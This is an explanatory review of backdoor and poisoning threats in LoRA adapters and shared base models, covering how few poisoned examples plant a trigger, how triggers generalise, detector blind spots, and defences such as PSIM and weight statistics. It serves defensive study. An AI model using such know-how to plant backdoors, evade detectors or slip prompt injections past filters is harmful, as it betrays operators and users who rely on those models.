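# Trust assumptions and supply-chain threats in parameter-efficient fine-tuning

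## How adapters are made and shared, and what it means to trust a component

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) methods adapt a large neural network to a particular job by training a small number of added parameters while the original weights stay frozen. A hospital that wants a language model to summarise discharge letters, for instance, can train a few million new parameters and leave the model's existing eight billion unchanged. The training produces a small file, the adapter, which is useless without the frozen model it attaches to, called the base model. People publish and download adapters in very large numbers. Often the person who runs an adapted model made neither the base model nor the adapter, and has never seen the training data for either.

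### The arithmetic of an adapter

The commonest PEFT method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the signal passing through each layer. Take one of them, W0, with d rows and k columns. Ordinary fine-tuning would adjust every entry. LoRA leaves W0 alone and learns a correction to it, and the correction has to be the product of two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank. For an input x, the layer then computes

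h = W0x + (α/r)BAx

where α is a constant that the trainer picks. Dividing it by r means that someone who tries a different rank has less to retune. B starts out as all zeros, so at the first step of training the adapted model and the base model are identical. Every difference that appears later, wanted or unwanted, sits in A and B.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 LoRA for it has 4096 × 16 numbers in B and as many in A, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. Over a whole model the share can be far lower, because the trainer need not adapt every matrix. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of matrix, at rank 4, and the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions of GPT-3 would take about 35 terabytes as full copies, but 354 gigabytes as one base model and a hundred adapters.

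One of the two ways to deploy an adapter is to attach it at run time. The software keeps W0 and the correction separate in memory and adds their outputs for each input. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the documentation for the most widely shared tools, describes how an operator can load several named adapters onto one base model, switch between them, or disable them all. Attaching adapters this way can slow responses. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) describes a production image-generation service with 874 adapters, where 22.3% of requests included an adapter and a single adapter increased response time by 66.1%.

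The other way is merging, in which the operator computes W = W0 + (α/r)BA once, stores the result and runs it like any other model, with no slowdown. Several adapters can go into the same sum, each with its own coefficient. Merging matters for security because the recipient gets one full-sized set of weights instead of a separate adapter file that someone can inspect or switch off. A recipient who has an exact copy of W0 can subtract it to recover the correction, up to rounding. If their copy is slightly different, they get the correction plus the difference between the two copies, and may not know it.

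### From small files to mass sharing

Adapter files are small enough to be easy to upload and try. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) examined six public adapters listed for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and the files ranged from 13 to 640 megabytes. The base model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. People share adapters mostly on Hugging Face, a public repository where anyone with an account can post models, adapters and datasets.

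Nobody seems to have published an exact current count of adapters. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to detect tampered adapters, put the number on Hugging Face at more than 10,000 in January 2024. Two years later, *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) referred to "hundreds of thousands". The number grew more than tenfold if both figures cover the same sort of file. Hugging Face's own survey, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), reported 13 million users, over 2 million public models and over 500,000 public datasets. About half of the models had fewer than 200 total downloads, so a typical upload has had few earlier users who might have noticed a problem.

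### The pipeline, and who controls each step

Between the first training of a base model and a reply on somebody's screen there are seven steps, and control changes hands several times.

| Step | What happens | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A developer trains the full weights and publishes them | A company or laboratory, or a stranger who has re-uploaded or compressed a copy |
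| Adaptation data | Someone gathers the examples on which the adapter will train | The adapter's producer, who may take them from public datasets or from users |
| Training run | Software fits A and B to the examples | The producer, or a company that sells fine-tuning as a service |
| Adapter file | The software writes out A and B with a short configuration file | The producer |
| Repository | A public site lists the file and serves it to anyone who asks | The site, together with whoever holds the publishing account |
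| Merging | Someone adds one or more adapters to the base model's weights | The user, or an intermediary who then publishes the merged model |
| Deployment | An operator loads the model and answers requests with it | The operator |

An adapter's publisher often chooses the base model too, although the table makes it look like the user's choice. The adapter's configuration file names a base model. According to Hugging Face's documentation, when a user requests the adapter, the standard software reads that name, loads the base model and applies the adapter to it. Users choose the base model themselves only if they load it first and then attach the adapter.

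An adapter's label can also be wrong. Aharon and colleagues examined one adapter whose page said it was compatible with Llama 3.1, but whose configuration file named Llama 3, an earlier model with different weights. Another, advertised as a coding specialist, contained a correction so close to zero that it changed nothing. They then checked 80 randomly chosen public LoRAs to see whether the base model matched exactly and whether the correction was large enough to matter, and six passed both checks. Most failures were mismatched bases, and some of these may be harmless because the check requires the names to match exactly. The results are evidence of carelessness, not malice, but mislabeling on this scale helps attackers because a wrong label on a tampered file would hardly stand out.

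A "base" may also descend from a long line of other models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced parentage among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One language model from IBM had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, many of them made by independent developers. Someone who trains an adapter on a fourth-generation model relies on the author of every model in that line. Yet about a third of the models on the site had no model card, the document in which a publisher describes what a model is and how it was made.

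Merging adapters means relying on more publishers at once. Liu and colleagues collected 958 user-made LoRAs for Llama 3.1 8B and tested whether mixing them could improve performance on new tasks. Mixing could beat the base model, but it gave little improvement over training one new LoRA on the same hundred examples. When the mix included that new LoRA, replacing the user-made LoRAs with ones filled with random numbers gave about the same performance. For this use, at least, the user has to trust many unknown publishers for little benefit.

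Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, classify attackers who target this pipeline by what they can access. Some can only add examples to the training data, which is the most common assumption in the research. Others can edit a model's weights directly, release a finished adapter for download, or send data to a commercial fine-tuning service and observe the output. Repository files can also carry ordinary malware, and *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) documents four live samples from Hugging Face.

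### Backdoors, and how researchers score them

Most of this research concerns backdoors, which are harmful hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Sun and colleagues write a backdoor as a function with two branches, in which the model returns what the attacker wants if the trigger is present and what a clean model would return otherwise. The trigger may be a rare word or a fixed sentence, but Li and colleagues point out that researchers have also used long templates, themes and cues that carry over from one language to another, so it is safer to think of a trigger as a condition on the input than as a particular word or phrase.

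Two metrics measure how well a backdoor works. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model behaves as the attacker intended. Clean accuracy is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger.

Suppose an adapter makes a language model classify film reviews as positive or negative, and an attacker wants every review containing a certain phrase to be labeled positive. The model labels 940 of 1,000 ordinary reviews correctly, a clean accuracy of 94%. When a tester adds the phrase to 500 negative reviews, the model labels 480 of them positive, an attack success rate (ASR) of 96%. With a benign adapter, the model labels 945 of the ordinary reviews correctly and mislabels 30 of the 500 altered reviews as positive, which would count as an ASR of 6% even though there was no attack. A low ASR therefore means little without the benign adapter's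 error rate for comparison. A user who doesn't know the phrase can run only the test on ordinary reviews, where the two adapters differ by half a percentage point.

In the scenario Sun and colleagues describe, the attacker checks the attack success rate (ASR) to see whether the backdoor works, and keeps ordinary performance high because users won't download an adapter that performs poorly. After uploading the adapter, the attacker can no longer influence what users do with it. The defender has the adapter's weights but doesn't know the trigger or the training data.

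A backdoor is different from a general loss of safety behaviour, though the two are easy to confuse because both can lead a model to give harmful answers. Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, and further fine-tuning can weaken that training for every user, without a trigger. Li and colleagues call this safety alignment drift, a term they also use for models that begin to refuse harmless requests. Drift can happen without an attacker, and in their experiments wholly benign training examples were enough to damage the safety behaviour of models that had it. A single attack can also cause both a backdoor and drift.

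A tester can detect drift by giving the base model and the adapted model the same few hundred harmful requests and comparing the number of refusals. This comparison will miss a backdoor unless one of the requests happens to satisfy the trigger. A good score on a safety test is therefore decent evidence against drift but weak evidence against a backdoor.

### What it means to trust a component

Since the user can't simply test for the trigger, defences compare the adapter with a reference, such as a base model, a set of known adapters or a publisher's record. The reference is a trusted component, meaning a part of the pipeline that a defence assumes has not been tampered with and does not check. The term describes the defence's design, so a trusted component may not deserve the trust.

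Any such defence therefore gives only a conditional guarantee, of the form "if X is clean, then Y will be caught". The base-model check in Aharon and colleagues, for example, compares the name in the adapter's configuration file with the name of the model under test. If the file is truthful, the check will catch an adapter trained on the wrong base. But the adapter's publisher writes that file and could pass the check by entering the expected name. The check also assumes that the base model itself is trustworthy. In this case the expected name belonged to a copy of Llama 3.1 under the account of Nous Research, a group separate from Meta. These limits are not a fault in the study, which set out to measure how merging degrades a model's skills, and Aharon and colleagues state that a backdoored adapter could pass both of their checks.

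A defense that assumes a component can be trusted may fail in two ways. The assumption may be false, because the configuration file contains false information or the base model has a backdoor of its own. Or the assumption may be true and the method may still miss kinds of attack that its designers never tried. More testing against new attacks helps with the second problem but not the first, since the tests will normally have used a trustworthy component.

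The most common component in work on adapters is a trusted adapter pool, a set of adapters that someone assumes to be clean. A detector can use the pool as a reference for what clean adapters look like. Sun and colleagues, for example, built their detector on a benchmark of 13,300 labelled adapters, some clean and some deliberately backdoored. Defenders can also merge adapters from the pool with a suspect one, in the hope of diluting whatever is wrong with it. Finally, an organisation can use the pool as an approved list of the adapters its staff or customers may load.

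The grounds for calling a set of adapters "trusted" are usually the least documented thing about it. Liu and colleagues gathered 958 adapters, among the largest and most realistic collections assembled for merging. They kept only files with a stated licence and in the safetensors format, and they discarded those whose dimensions did not fit the stated base model or whose weights were abnormally large or not numbers. Those filters suited a study of performance, but an adapter with a working backdoor could pass all of them.

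## Poisoned fine-tuning data: a classifier adapter and 25 bad examples

An attacker who can add examples to an adapter's training data needs no access to the base model, the training software or the repository. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measures how few bad examples it takes to put a backdoor into a small security tool, then tries to detect the backdoor without looking at the data.

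The tool is a classifier for prompt injections, text written to make an AI application ignore its developer's instructions. An application can pass each incoming prompt through the classifier and block the ones it labels as injections. Lelle trained rank-16 adapters for this classifier on Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. The public dataset had 546 training examples and 116 test examples, 60 of which were injections. Lelle added injections with a trigger and the wrong label, "benign", to some copies of the training set. The trigger was a citation of one section of RFC 8472, one of the numbered Requests for Comments that define many Internet protocols. If the backdoor works, anyone who knows the citation can get an injection past the filter.

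In Lelle's scenario, as in Sun and colleagues', an attacker produces the adapter, and the user has its weights but not its training data. Lelle treats the base model as trusted, assuming that the attacker can't alter it because users can compare its hash, a short fingerprint of the file, with the published one. But the experiments changed only the data, so they also fit the case of an honest producer whose dataset someone else has poisoned.

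### How many examples it took

| Poisoned examples added | Training runs | Attack success rate (mean) | Clean accuracy (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.7% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.7% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 3 | 31.1% | 94.5% |
| 19 | 3 | 56.1% | 95.4% |
| 22 | 3 | 68.9% | 96.8% |
| 23 | 3 | 91.7% | 95.7% |
| 24 | 3 | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| 25 | 1 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | 94.8% |

Lelle's main result is that 25 poisoned examples, "4.2% of the training set", gave 100% attack success with 95% clean accuracy. The percentage is slightly off, because 25 of 546 examples is 4.6%, while 4.2% is 23 examples. The 100% figure comes from a single training run. With 23 and 24 examples, attack success averaged above 90% over three runs each. Clean accuracy hardly changes anywhere in the table, so a user who runs the ordinary test set will see nothing wrong.

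With 18 to 22 poisoned examples, the outcome depended heavily on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. At 22, the standard deviation across three seeds was 21.7 percentage points. Lelle infers that some injections make better poisoned examples than others. That may be right, but the seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment can't separate these causes. The variation matters little to a dishonest producer, who can train several adapters and publish the one that works. An outsider who slips examples into someone else's dataset gets one attempt and may never learn whether it worked.

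Attack success also depended on adapter rank. With 25 poisoned examples, rank-8 adapters averaged 52.8% attack success over three runs, while rank-32 adapters reached 100%. Clean accuracy was about the same at every rank. This gives an honest producer with doubtful data a reason to try a lower rank, but only a mild one, because Lelle did not test rank 8 with more than 25 poisoned examples, and a larger number might have raised attack success to 100%.

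The attack worked better on the larger Qwen 2.5 model. With 15 poisoned examples, the average attack success rate was 96.1% on the 7B model and 31.1% on the 1.5B model. On Llama 3.2 1B, three runs with 25 examples averaged 70.6%, though one reached only about 30%. Two sizes of Qwen are too few to establish a trend, but the result is evidence against the idea that more capable base models are better at resisting bad data.

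### What sets off the backdoor

Lelle tested how closely a user's guess must match a hidden trigger by putting 42 different phrases in front of the test injections. On the adapter with 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs worked 96% of the time, and RFC citations with no section number worked 90% of the time. Citations in the same format from the standards publishers ISO and NIST, the web-security group OWASP, and the software-weakness catalogue CWE worked only 17% of the time. With 25 poisoned examples, the corresponding rates were 92%, 81% and 20%.

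Lelle expected the adapter to learn the general pattern of an authority followed by a section number, reasoning that a general pattern would be easier to fit into a low-rank correction. Instead, it learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number. Lelle calls this token-level generalisation. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model processes as one unit. The response to other RFC citations developed as the number of poisoned examples increased. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFC citations worked 26% of the time.

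Any RFC citation would expose this backdoor, so the searcher doesn't need the exact phrase. But a searcher who tried one ISO citation and one NIST citation, as a sample of official-looking references, would mostly miss it.

The set of phrases that activate the backdoor also changes with the base model. When Lelle trained Llama 3.2 1B on the same poisoned data, the model responded mainly to "per", the first word of the trigger. In the two adapters where the attack worked well, phrases starting with "per" succeeded 84% and 90% of the time, compared with 6% and 10% for other phrases. A control phrase of rare words beginning with "perfunctory" should have had no effect, but it succeeded at least 85% of the time, apparently because Llama's tokenizer splits the word so that "per" becomes a separate token.

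A second trigger was a longer phrase of mostly ordinary words that reads like an administrator's authorisation. On Qwen 1.5B it produced a third pattern, with attack success averaging 79.4%. Close variants of the phrase also worked, but unrelated phrases worked 3% of the time or less, and no single word seemed to cause the effect. Lelle can't yet explain why a model learns to respond to one feature of a trigger rather than another, so someone searching for a trigger still has little idea which words to try, even if they know the base model.

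### Probing the adapter's behaviour

Lelle built two detectors, and the first tests behaviour. It puts each of 21 candidate phrases in front of a set of known injections. For each phrase p, it records r(p), the share of injections that the adapter then labels benign. Two numbers summarise the results:

mean = average of r(p) over all phrases

gap = largest r(p) − mean

A large gap means one phrase works far better than the rest, as happens with a weak or narrow backdoor. A high mean suggests that several phrases work. One clean adapter had a gap of 0.015 and a mean of 0.002, while the adapter trained with 25 poisoned examples had a gap of 0.70 and a mean of 0.30.

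To set a threshold, Lelle used 34 adapters, 4 clean and 30 trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. A gap above 0.025 picked out all 30 poisoned adapters and none of the clean ones. This held even when Lelle removed the exact trigger from the list, because other RFC citations remained. After Lelle removed every RFC citation and reset the thresholds, the detector caught 25 of the 30 using the gap and 26 using the mean. All the adapters it missed had 15 to 19 poisoned examples, where the backdoor was unreliable.

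The original threshold worked on other base models without adjustment. On Qwen 7B, the clean adapter had a gap of 0.016 and the six poisoned ones had gaps of 0.38 or more. On Llama 1B, the detector classified one clean and three poisoned adapters correctly. Lelle considers this portability the study's strongest result. But the samples are small, and the phrase list always contained something close to the trigger. On Llama this was partly luck, because many of the phrases started with "per".

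The second trigger shows how much the test depends on the list of phrases. When Lelle left out every phrase related to it, the three poisoned adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and the clean one had 0.029, so the gap could not separate them. The mean did a little better, catching two of the three poisoned adapters, with the third right on the threshold. Even with the related phrases back in the list, the clean adapter's gap was 0.031, above the 0.025 limit, which would have been a false alarm. Four clean adapters were probably too few to show how high a clean adapter can score.

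A two-label classifier is also an easy case for this method. The user knows that the harmful outcome is an injection labelled benign, and only has to guess the phrase. With an adapter for chat or programming, the user would have to guess the harmful behaviour as well.

### Reading the weights

The second detector computes the correction BA for each weight matrix that the adapter corrects, then takes its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It divides each norm by the square root of the number of entries so that matrices of different sizes are comparable. On Qwen 1.5B this gives 196 numbers, one per matrix, and the detector takes their standard deviation. The computation doesn't require running the model and takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

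The detector perfectly separated the clean and poisoned adapters in the same set of 34. Clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 0.0001), and poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119. The detector caught every adapter that the behavioural test had missed when run without RFC phrases. It did much worse elsewhere. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

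| Base model | Clean and poisoned adapters | AUC, standard deviation of the norms | AUC, mean of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

On Qwen 7B, changing the random seed moved the statistic more than poisoning the data did. Lelle tried 19 weight statistics there, and the best caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without a false alarm. On Llama 1B, the mean of the norms worked where the standard deviation had failed. This is weak evidence, though, because Lelle reports ten statistics for Llama, and with only three poisoned and three clean adapters, a meaningless statistic would rank all the poisoned ones highest one time in twenty. Thresholds also don't carry over between ranks. The one from rank 16 flags no adapters at rank 8 and every adapter, including the clean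 ones, at rank 32.

It is not certain what the statistic measures, even on Qwen 1.5B. The adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples had no working backdoor but still scored above the clean range, and the one with 10 scored higher than the average for 20. Lelle trained all the clean adapters on the same 546 examples, so the detector may be responding to any change in the training data. If so, it could flag an adapter from an honest producer who used a slightly different dataset. Sun and colleagues instead trained their detector on thousands of labelled adapters, so it depends on trustworthy labels rather than a hand-picked statistic.

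### Whether the count or the share matters

Suppose a producer adds 100,000 clean examples to a dataset that contains 25 poisoned ones. The poisoned share falls to 0.025%. Lelle never varied the amount of clean data, so those results don't show whether the danger would fall too.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of clean fine-tuning data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Their best-known result is that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the hundredfold increase in clean data made little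 difference.

They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service. One backdoor made the model answer in German. Its attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

For the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues fitted the formula

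ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the slow growth is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

It is less clear that the rule holds for adapters. Souly and colleagues do not name any PEFT method for the Llama experiments. OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes models, though Souly and colleagues think it "very likely" used something like LoRA. They name LoRA only for a later experiment, where they used it to teach a poisoned Pythia model to follow instructions before trying to remove the backdoor. Lelle's results on rank suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed will vary with the adapter's capacity, whether or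 not it varies with dataset size.

Two features of the design also limit what the results show about the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues trained on each dataset once, so a larger dataset meant longer training and the model still saw every poisoned example. Lelle fixed the length of training at enough steps to go through 571 examples between five and six times. With more clean data, the model would have seen each poisoned example fewer times, and the poisoned share might well have mattered. In the Llama experiments, the clean data that grew was ordinary instruction-following. The examples that directly opposed the backdoor (harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals) always matched the poisoned ones in number, so the experiments don't rule out that a larger supply of them would help.

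Later training on about 100 German questions with English answers reduced the attack success of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. However, Souly and colleagues knew which behaviour to train against, knowledge that a producer who suspects an unknown backdoor would lack. It is sensible for producers to assume that a dataset is not safe merely because a tiny percentage of it is bad.

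### When harmless-looking data does harm

An honest producer can read the data, and in Lelle's case reading it would probably have been enough. Twenty-five obvious injections with the label "benign", all opening with the same odd citation, would stand out in a file of 571 examples. Larger datasets call for automatic filters, and these can do badly when the poisoned examples are well written. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, to take a recent test, describes poisoned question-and-answer pairs that looked like ordinary material for their subject. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three text anomaly detectors and a language model as a judge, and most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 and missed more than half. (F1 combines the share of poisoned examples that a filter finds with the share of its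 alarms that are correct, and a perfect filter scores 1.)

Some harmful data passes toxicity filters because it isn't toxic. Benign examples, for instance, can cause safety drift. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which 100 of them severely weakened a model's safety behaviour.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) offers producers a more promising check. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's weights. The method compares each example's gradient with the gradients of unsafe behaviour, so that the producer can remove the closest matches before training. Examples that look unrelated can have similar gradients. Those the method flagged included records of failed tool calls and very direct answers, which few human reviewers would think to remove. The producer still has to supply examples of the unsafe behaviour, so the method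 could miss a kind of harm that nobody thought of.

Subliminal learning is even harder to catch by reading the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) defines the standard setup as one in which the student and the teacher start from the same base model.

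*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains why the shared start could matter. Let θ0 be the weights that both models start from, and let the teacher's weights be θ0 + εu, where u is a direction of length 1 and ε is the distance moved. Training on the teacher's output moves the student from θ0 by a small step δ. Its squared distance from the teacher then changes by

‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · u)

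If δ points even slightly in the direction of u, the second term is positive and, for a small enough step, outweighs the first. The student then moves closer to the teacher, whatever the training examples appear to be about. The argument assumes that training on number sequences produces a step in that direction, but doesn't prove it.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on how the student is trained. With Qwen 2.5 7B and a teacher that preferred wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After LoRA training, it mentioned them in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, the effect disappeared. The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, also mattered. One student, trained with a prompt naming ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that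 prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA settings and an unstable way to pass on a trait. That fairly describes their experiments, but the risk to adapters remains, because producers normally use LoRA at moderate rank and an operator may well use the same system prompt that the producer used in training. A trait that appears under only some prompts also behaves much like a backdoor, and a tester with the wrong prompt would miss it. The trait may also change as it passes to the student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports, from tests with 30 colour preferences, that a teacher's preference can strengthen related preferences in the student.

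Some related methods come closer to a security backdoor than the transfer of favourite animals and colours does. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), subtitled "Data Poisoning can Survive Data-Level Defences", tests six defences that work on the data. In some of the tests, the defender knows exactly how the attack works and what it targets. A producer can guard against basic subliminal learning more simply, by finding out which model generated the data and not training an adapter on the same base. This requires an honest record of where the data came from, which the producer can't get by reading the data.

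### What the producer and the user can each check

An honest producer with bad data can inspect the examples, remove suspicious ones, retrain and compare the results. These checks don't protect the user from a dishonest producer, who can skip them, invent the results, or publish a clean dataset beside an adapter trained on a different one. Lelle's experiments probably understate what such a producer could do, because the adapters came from ordinary training on bad data, with no tuning to evade the two detectors.

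| Check | Who can run it | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or filtering the data | Producer | Harmful examples looking unusual |
| Comparing gradients with unsafe behaviour | Producer | Reference examples that cover the harm in question |
| Recording which person or model supplied the data | Producer | The supplier's honesty |
| Measuring clean accuracy | Producer and user | A backdoor that damages ordinary performance, which Lelle's did not |
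| Probing with candidate phrases | Producer and user | A phrase list that comes near the trigger, and a known harmful outcome |
| Comparing weight statistics | Producer and user | Clean adapters for the same base model and rank |

A user could train the clean adapters for the last check, since Lelle's classifier used a public dataset. But someone with suitable data and the means to train several adapters has less reason to download a stranger's. The user could also try to repair the adapter. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) examines SafeLoRA, a remedy for safety drift that adjusts a finished adapter to preserve the base model's safety behaviour. Li and colleagues' survey compares a wider range of such repairs.

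Users can also watch for the trigger while the adapter is running, so they don't have to guess it beforehand. *LoRAScan* (2026) looks for sudden spikes in the adapter's internal signal when a prompt arrives. On a DeepSeek model, it cut the success rates of three kinds of backdoor from 86–100% to below 5%, without changing the model's measured behaviour on clean prompts. It reads the signal from the adapter's own matrices, so it can't work once the operator has merged the adapter into the base model.

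## A poisoned base model under a clean adapter

Training an adapter on carefully checked data can still produce a backdoored model if the base model already contained the backdoor. LoRA doesn't change the base weights, so the finished model will respond to the trigger unless the adapter's update happens to counteract the backdoor.

### How much of the backdoor survives

Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, put backdoors into five language models, fine-tuned each model on clean data, and tested how often the triggers still worked. The models were BERT and RoBERTa, which are older and have a few hundred million parameters, and LLaMA, Vicuna and MPT, which have about 7 billion. Before the clean fine-tuning, every backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) above 95%.

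The main test used SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences that the model labels positive or negative. Zhao and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and with three methods that freeze the model and train a few artificial tokens to go with the user's text: prompt tuning, P-tuning v1 and P-tuning v2. The table gives the ASR that remained when the trigger was a rare string of letters and the attacker knew the user's task but not the user's data. There are no P-tuning v2 results for the larger models.

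| Base model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning | P-tuning v1 | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.6% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| RoBERTa | 13.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 43.8% |
| LLaMA | 33.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Vicuna | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| MPT | 32.8% | 100% | 99.5% | 98.5% | – |

LoRA removed almost nothing. Clean accuracy gave no warning either, since LLaMA with LoRA scored 95.9% with the backdoor and 96.0% without it.

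Full fine-tuning did better on most models, but it barely affected Vicuna. Its effect also depended on whether the attacker had the user's training data. With a fixed sentence as the trigger, full fine-tuning cut LLaMA's ASR to 14.2% when the attacker had prepared the backdoor on other reviews, but the ASR stayed at 99.7% when the attacker had used the user's own data. LoRA left it at 100% in both cases.

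LoRA fine-tuning weakened the backdoor most when the trigger was a sentence structure rather than particular words. When the attacker again lacked the user's data, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was between 71% and 79% on BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ordinary training sentences sometimes had the same structure as the trigger, so training on clean data weakened the backdoor.

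On CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, the ASR was still 98% or more for the rare string and the fixed sentence even after full fine-tuning. Some of that may not be due to the backdoor, because the attacker's target was label 0, which in CoLA normally means "unacceptable", and a sentence with stray words arguably is unacceptable. Zhao and colleagues don't report how a clean model labels the same altered sentences.

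### PSIM, a filter that uses the backdoor against itself

If PEFT can't remove a backdoor, then an add-on trained on nonsense can't remove it either. Zhao and colleagues built a defence on this, the Poisoned Sample Identification Module (PSIM). It works in four steps:

1. The user copies the clean training set and replaces its labels with random ones.
2. The user trains a second add-on with this copy, over the same suspect base model. The labels have no relation to the text, so the resulting model is unsure about ordinary inputs. With two labels, its confidence is close to 50%.
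3. If an input contains the trigger, the backdoor still pushes this second model towards the attacker's label, with high confidence.
4. In use, every input goes through the second model first. If its confidence is above a threshold, usually 0.7, the system rejects the input. Otherwise the real classifier handles it.

On LLaMA with LoRA, PSIM cut the ASR from 100% to 0% for both the rare string and the fixed sentence, and clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. An older defence, ONION, deletes words that make a sentence improbable. It reduced the ASR to 21.5% for the rare string but only to 93.8% for the fixed sentence, presumably because each word in that sentence is ordinary.

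PSIM did worse in other cases. With the sentence-structure trigger, ASR was still 29.0% on LLaMA with LoRA and 50.2% with prompt tuning. On BERT with the fixed-sentence trigger, ASR was still 17.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.3%.

Unlike most defences, PSIM doesn't assume that the base model is clean. It still takes several things on trust:

- The training data must not contain the trigger. If it does, the random labels weaken the very association that PSIM relies on, which may be why it struggles with sentence structures.
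- The backdoor must produce a confident answer among the user's own labels. A chat model that writes free text has no such fixed set.
- The threshold must suit a trigger that the user has never seen. Zhao and colleagues set it by hand and list this as a limitation.
- Whoever runs the model must keep the filter in place, because the backdoor is still there behind it.

### Why clean training leaves the trigger alone

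A one-layer classifier can illustrate the problem. It scores a review from three numbers: x1 counts words of praise, x2 counts words of complaint, and x3 is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The score is w1x1 + w2x2 + w3x3, and a score above zero means "positive". The poisoned base model has weights (2, −2, 10). A review with one word of complaint and no words of praise scores −2, which is correct. Adding the trigger raises the score to 8, so the model labels the review positive.

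Training changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. Because x3 is 0 in every clean review, the gradient for the third weight is zero no matter how many reviews the user has or how long training lasts. If training doubles the other two weights, the model becomes (4, −4, 10) and the triggered complaint scores 6, so its label is still wrong.

The same holds for a full weight matrix W. A training example with layer input x contributes the gradient gxᵀ, where g is the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output. Multiplying this gradient by a trigger direction t gives g(x · t), which is zero if x has no component along t.

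This example also applies to full fine-tuning, because training could change all three weights. Full fine-tuning could shrink the trigger weight slightly through weight decay, a common setting that pulls every trained weight towards zero. LoRA freezes the base weights, so weight decay can't shrink them. LoRA's correction may alter the response to the trigger by accident, because its matrix A starts with random numbers, but the clean data doesn't push that change in a useful direction.

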